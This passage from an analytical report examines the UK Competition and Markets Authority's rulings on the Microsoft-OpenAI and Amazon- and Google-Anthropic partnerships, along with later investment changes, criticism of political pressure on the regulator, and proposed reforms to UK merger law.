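The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but that it could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI had found other investors, obtained other compute and made deals with other companies, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. This is a reasonable reading of the situation in March 2025, but the CMA relied particularly on the recent changes in compute and wrote only that Microsoft did not "currently" have de facto control. It made no separate finding about 2023 or 2024, when OpenAI still depended on Microsoft for all its compute.

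The CMA also made no finding on harm, although it had named several possible kinds. Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which could weaken competition in cloud services and office software, where Microsoft was already strong. The partnership might affect the supply of specialised AI compute, because OpenAI was an important customer. The two companies also competed directly in foundation models and chatbots.

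### What has changed since the rulings

The CMA judged each partnership as it stood at the time of the decision, and all three have since changed a great deal. By April 2026 Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, twice the sum in the ruling, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. That month Amazon announced another $5 billion and up to $20 billion later, and Anthropic promised in return to spend $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Google committed $10 billion four days after Anthropic announced the Amazon deal, and agreed to invest another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

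Both companies invested at a valuation of $350 billion. Other investors had offered to value Anthropic at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The two companies may have secured the lower valuation because they supply scarce compute, which gives them bargaining power, though Anthropic may also have accepted it in exchange for better supply terms.

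When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google held 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Neither stake carries votes, and Anthropic's founders control the company through a special share. Amazon would own 23.6% if it converted all its notes, but a conversion cap that it chose not to waive prevents this.

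Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google have grown even more. It must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

These figures make the case for material influence stronger than it was in 2024. Anthropic has less freedom to leave either supplier, and it reaches far more of its customers through companies that sell competing models. But it has more than one supplier and its investors still lack votes, both of which counted heavily in Alphabet's favour. The size tests would probably be a much smaller obstacle now, because Anthropic's UK turnover has very likely passed the current threshold and the hybrid test offers another route to jurisdiction.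 A new Amazon case would therefore probably depend on whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic, which the CMA did not decide in 2024.

OpenAI has become even less dependent on Microsoft's compute. In early 2026 Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal that included a cloud commitment of about $100 billion, The Next Web reported. OpenAI's restructuring was still a plan when Bamford signed the ruling, and the CMA noted that nobody knew how large Microsoft's stake would be or what rights would come with it. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had completed the restructuring, which left Microsoft with roughly 27% of the new company. Under the same test as before, the restructuring would create a new merger situation only if it gave Microsoft de facto control.

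The CMA does not appear to have opened a formal inquiry into any of these changes. In June 2026, the latest entry on its OpenAI case page was the publication of the full ruling in April 2025. Its intelligence staff may have looked at the new investments without announcing it. The CMA has also signalled that it is stepping back from global deals, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Update*.

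The usual four months for reviewing the April 2026 investments have passed, but Google bought about $10 billion more shares when Anthropic listed in November. If the CMA found that Google's purchases had together given Google material influence over Anthropic, it could in principle treat them as one deal dated to the last purchase. It would then have until about March 2027 to refer the deal to Phase 2.

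## Criticism of the rulings, the CMA's replies and changes to the merger regime

Campaigners thought the CMA had let Microsoft off in the OpenAI ruling because the government wanted it to. Lawyers who advise companies objected that the CMA had spent more than a year on a deal it had no power to review.

### Political pressure

On the day of the ruling, Rosa Curling, co-executive director of the British digital rights group Foxglove, said the CMA had "sat on this decision for over a year" and then found nothing wrong within weeks of a former Amazon boss becoming its chair, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. She took this as a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator.

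Events in the preceding months support the charge to some extent. In October 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, suggested in a speech to investors that the CMA was not taking economic growth seriously enough, according to Macfarlanes' *The likely implications for UK competition policy of Andy Burnham's premiership*. On 24 December the government asked the CMA for five measurable commitments that would raise business confidence and investment. In its January reply, *Response to correspondence from government*, the CMA said it fully supported the focus on growth.

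On 21 January 2025, six weeks before Bamford signed the OpenAI ruling, the government announced that the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, had stepped down two years into a five-year term. It appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, as interim chair. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, reportedly said Bokkerink had recognised that it was time to move on, but the BBC reported that the government had removed him because it disliked his response to its call for growth. Ronan Scanlan, a lawyer and former deputy director at the CMA, similarly said in ION Analytics' *CMA chair removal heightens uncertainty around pro-growth pivot* that a government that thinks a regulator isn't listening will "change the name on the door".

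One reply is that the chair does not decide merger cases. An unnamed competition lawyer told ION Analytics that the change of chair was "Davos theatre", since independent panels make the decisions that big companies dislike and the staff report to the chief executive, Sarah Cardell. But the panels decide only Phase 2 cases, and the OpenAI case never reached that stage. Bamford decided it, and he sits on the board that Gurr chairs. Curling offered the BBC no evidence beyond the timing that Gurr had influenced the decision.

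The earlier cases are a better reply. While Bokkerink was chair, the CMA found that Microsoft's partnership with Mistral and both Anthropic partnerships did not qualify for review. The Amazon ruling is particularly awkward for Foxglove, because Amazon, Gurr's former employer, got its result before Starmer's speech and almost four months before Gurr arrived. The Alphabet ruling is weaker evidence because it came a month after the speech.

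These cases show that officials were willing to let AI partnerships proceed before the change of chair, but not that they would have done the same for Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI, whereas it had not found that Amazon, Alphabet or Microsoft had material influence in any of the earlier cases.

The CMA also published its reasons, which relied particularly on OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft for compute. Microsoft had announced the looser compute terms on 21 January, the same day the government announced Bokkerink's departure, so it is impossible to tell from the dates whether the new contract or the new chair mattered more. There is also no clear legal line between material influence and de facto control, so an official under pressure could have reached this result without writing anything false. Internal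 records of what the case team thought in December 2024 would be much better evidence than the final text.

When the BBC asked the CMA about Foxglove's comments, the CMA pointed to a LinkedIn post by Bamford. He had written that the findings on jurisdiction did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health" on competition, and that the CMA had to work within the remit set by Parliament. This answers Curling's claim that the CMA had found everything "absolutely fine", because the CMA had made no finding on harm. But the CMA's motive remains open to question, since a regulator that wanted to avoid a dispute might also have preferred to end the case on jurisdiction.

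The government clearly did put pressure on the CMA as an institution. Whether that pressure changed the OpenAI ruling remains unproven.

### Delay and uncertainty

The OpenAI inquiry ran for 15 months, from December 2023 to March 2025, but the statutory limit of 40 working days applied only to its last two days. The formal stage began after about 310 working days. The CMA's average for preliminary work on a merger used to be 65 working days, according to *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026), the Department for Business and Trade's consultation paper on reform.

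OpenAI was the extreme case, but Weil points out that companies in four of the five AI cases, including Mistral, were investigated for two to fifteen months before the CMA found that it had no jurisdiction. Scanlan criticised UK merger control more broadly, calling it over-engineered and extremely expensive. He said it takes up a great deal of managers' time and usually ends in an unconditional clearance.

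"We are not blind to the length of time that this investigation has taken," Bamford wrote. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* quotes him blaming the complexity of the case, the changing arrangements between the companies, and a wish on both sides to keep talking as these changed.

The published ruling supports part of this explanation. Between September 2024 and January 2025, OpenAI revised its account of Microsoft's influence, raised money from new investors and obtained looser terms for compute. Officials had good reason not to rule on a contract that was about to change. But these events explain the last six months of the inquiry better than the previous nine.

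The delay may also have affected the result. The CMA judges a partnership as it stands when it decides, so a long inquiry gives companies time to remove the terms that worry officials. If the CMA had ruled in mid-2024, it would have had to consider that OpenAI still got all its compute from Microsoft. It is unclear whether Microsoft loosened the terms because of the inquiry. The change was not a formal remedy, and the CMA's decision did not oblige Microsoft to keep it.

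Weil's complaint about uncertainty concerns the four-month limit for referring a deal to Phase 2. The press had widely reported Google's 2023 investments in Anthropic and their cloud partnership, but the CMA did not send its first enquiry letter until June 2024. The CMA argued that the side letter giving Google consultation rights had restarted the four-month period, because the companies had signed the latest version in August 2024 and had not made it public.

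Weil objects that the side letter seems to have had little bearing on the decision. If any unpublished agreement can restart the four-month time limit, companies cannot be sure that a deal they announced long ago is safe from review. This is a fair worry, but the CMA did examine the consultation rights as a possible source of influence. If undisclosed terms never affected the time limit, companies could publicise the harmless parts of a deal and wait four months before revealing the rest.

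### The reach of the law

Many business lawyers think the tests for jurisdiction are too loose. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* calls the UK's rules among the most flexible in the world and says the share of supply and material influence tests create significant uncertainty. Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime* says the legislation puts few limits on the CMA's jurisdiction. UK Private Capital, a trade body for investors, wants a test based on market shares and the replacement of material influence with "decisive influence", a higher standard used elsewhere. That would remove the basis on which the CMA examined the Anthropic partnerships.

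The Inflection ruling is probably this side's best example. Microsoft could hardly have predicted that the CMA would measure shares by visits to 14 chatbot websites, or that it would count ChatGPT as Microsoft's. But the Anthropic rulings show that the tests have limits. The CMA tried several ways of measuring Amazon and Anthropic's combined share, and none put it at 25% or more.

Campaigners have the opposite concern. Curling warned that the government was letting large technology companies "gobble up" the current generation of technology, as they had the last one. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told ION Analytics that Gurr's appointment was a major strategic blunder at a time when a few US companies were "tightening their grip over AI". Both criticised the government and the regulator rather than the wording of the Enterprise Act. In April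 2024, Cardell had said that the CMA itself had "real concerns" about an "interconnected web" of AI partnerships.

The OpenAI ruling supports the criticism that the law lets an investor escape review if it gains influence over a startup early enough and does not later acquire de facto control. The time limit for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed, so the CMA could not examine whether Microsoft's influence harmed competition.

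Parliament could let the CMA reopen old deals when the target grows, but investors in successful startups would then never know when they were safe from review. Business lawyers already complain about this uncertainty. The hybrid test does not solve this timing problem.

The CMA has other powers over partnerships that do not count as mergers. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits anticompetitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position. Under the digital markets regime, the CMA can also impose rules on companies it has designated as having strategic market status. It has designated Google for its search business, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

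These powers may not fill the gap soon. The CMA had planned a Digital Markets Unit of 200 people, but the unit had only 62 in early 2026, 16% fewer than when the regime began, according to Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*. The CMA was also proposing to accept informal commitments from Apple and Google on their mobile platforms instead of imposing binding requirements.

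The lawyers and the campaigners can both be right. The test for material influence is vague and easy to meet, so companies cannot tell which deals will attract an inquiry. But once an investor has had that influence for long enough, only a much larger change brings the partnership back within the CMA's jurisdiction.

### How the CMA's approach has changed

The CMA began to change its approach before it had a new chair. In November 2024 Cardell launched the "4Ps", a programme to improve pace, predictability, proportionality and process. It includes the target of 40 working days for preliminary work. The CMA also cut its target for straightforward Phase 1 cases from 35 working days to 25. The targets are not legal limits, so they would not necessarily prevent another inquiry like OpenAI's, where the facts kept changing.

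The CMA may also leave some international deals to other authorities. WilmerHale reports that the CMA encourages companies to explain why reviews elsewhere make a UK investigation unnecessary. This would avoid duplicated work, but it depends on another authority taking the case. If the CMA had left the Inflection deal to the European Commission and the German authority, none of the three would have ruled on whether the deal harmed competition.

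Bamford told a conference in June 2025 that UK merger control would give priority to "classic theories of harm" (Menon, 2025, *UK merger control to prioritize 'classic theories of harm,' senior enforcer says*). A theory of harm is an account of how a merger would damage competition. The classic ones include the loss of a direct competitor and a supplier's power to cut off its rivals.

This emphasis would not by itself exclude AI partnerships. In the Inflection case, the CMA had assessed the loss of a direct competitor, and one of its possible concerns about OpenAI was that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models. The change might matter more for arguments that a small developer could become an important competitor, because they rely on predictions about products that don't yet exist.

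The government confirmed Gurr as permanent chair on 27 February 2026, for five years. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee had approved him with reservations. According to Macfarlanes, its members worried about his past at Amazon, how his predecessor had left, and the risk that the CMA would put investment ahead of consumers. They suggested that ministers consider requiring him to stay out of any decision on giving Amazon strategic market status. He has reportedly since recused himself from any decision to open an investigation into whether Amazon should have that status.

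The committee also complained that the CMA had not blocked any mergers in the previous year. Macfarlanes points out that the CMA prohibited the catering company Aramark's purchase of Entier in January 2026. In September 2025 the CMA had also confirmed an earlier ban on Spreadex's purchase of Sporting Index.

Other figures do point to less intervention. In 2024/25 the CMA formally investigated 41 deals, cleared five at Phase 1 subject to remedies and referred seven to Phase 2, the fewest since 2020/21. In 2025/26 it opened fewer Phase 1 cases than in any other year of the current regime, and Phase 2 referrals and Phase 1 remedies were close to record lows.

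Gurr told the committee that the vast majority of mergers cause no concerns. That was presumably just as true in earlier years, so it does not explain the fall. A more cautious policy probably contributed, but the higher turnover threshold also put some deals outside the CMA's jurisdiction from January 2025. The totals cannot show whether the CMA has missed harmful mergers.

### Proposed changes to the law

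In January 2026 the government proposed to write some of this restraint into law. Its consultation paper described the tests for jurisdiction as "too open".

| Subject | Current law | Proposal of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supply | Six named criteria, or any other criterion | Only the six named criteria |
| Material influence and de facto control | No statutory list of factors | A closed list of factors |
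| Phase 2 decisions | Members of an independent panel | A committee or sub-committee of the CMA's board |
| Agreeing remedies after Phase 1 | Up to 10 working days | Up to 20 working days |

The proposal would limit the share of supply test to six criteria: value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and number of workers. The list does not include website visits, which the CMA used in the Inflection case. Officials could argue, however, that visits measure the quantity of a chatbot service. The CMA would also still choose which goods or services to count. This is a large part of its discretion, so the proposal would narrow the test less than it first appears to.

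The proposed list of factors for judging material influence covers shareholdings and votes, board seats, special voting or veto rights, access to confidential strategic information, and "commercial, financial, or consultancy arrangements". The last phrase is broad enough to include compute contracts, loans and rights to advise managers, so the CMA could still examine partnerships like those of 2024. The list omits an investor's expertise and standing in the industry, which the CMA considered in Google's case. Officials might still use them as evidence of how much weight an investor's advice carries, but probably could not rely on them alone.

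In its March 2026 response to the *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, the CMA told the government that it supports both lists and wants no further criteria. It regards the lists as close to its current practice, which suggests they would change few results. Ashurst thinks the proposals do not go far enough and will not make the regime more predictable. UK Private Capital considers the lists an improvement but notes that they remain broad and leave the CMA significant discretion.

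The law currently bars the CMA's chair and chief executive from taking part in Phase 2 decisions, even though they answer to Parliament for the CMA's work. Under the plan to replace the panel, senior staff and board members could decide these cases together with experts from an outside pool. At least half of each decision-making group would have to be outside experts or non-executive directors, and a finding of harm would still need a two-thirds majority. CMA staff would continue to make most Phase 1 decisions.

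The government argues that this would make decisions more consistent and show more clearly who is responsible for them. Some practitioners agree that the panel works badly. Scanlan said the panel often made the process more opaque, especially in negotiations over remedies.

In its response, *Refining the UK's competition regime* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA warns of confirmation bias at the CMA and a loss of business expertise. The consumer group Which? calls the government's reasons flawed in *DBT's consultation on refining our competition regime*. The CMA says its own rules would guard against confirmation bias, but it has not yet written them.

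The proposal also bears on Foxglove's complaint, because the CMA's chair, whom the business secretary appoints, could help to decide the most serious cases. A change of chair would then be harder to dismiss as merely symbolic. The board takes account of the government's "strategic steer", a statement of priorities that has emphasised growth since May 2025, and the CMA expects the reform to help the board ensure that Phase 2 decision-makers have regard to the board's policies. Ministers still could not decide individual cases, and companies could still challenge decisions before the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

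The CMA objected to one proposal, which would give ministers a formal role in approving or commenting on more of its guidance. It questioned whether this was consistent with its independence.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech in May. According to the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), the Bill would clarify the tests for jurisdiction and give the CMA's board a role in Phase 2 decisions, but the details would depend on the consultation. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister that summer. In September, Menon (2026) reported in *Burnham sticks with Starmer-era approach to UK competition policy* that Burnham's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had kept the pro-growth steer.

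At the end of October, officials were still analysing the responses, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* page. Until Parliament passes the Bill, the CMA can use any criterion it considers appropriate to measure shares of supply, and an independent panel will decide any AI case that reaches Phase 2.
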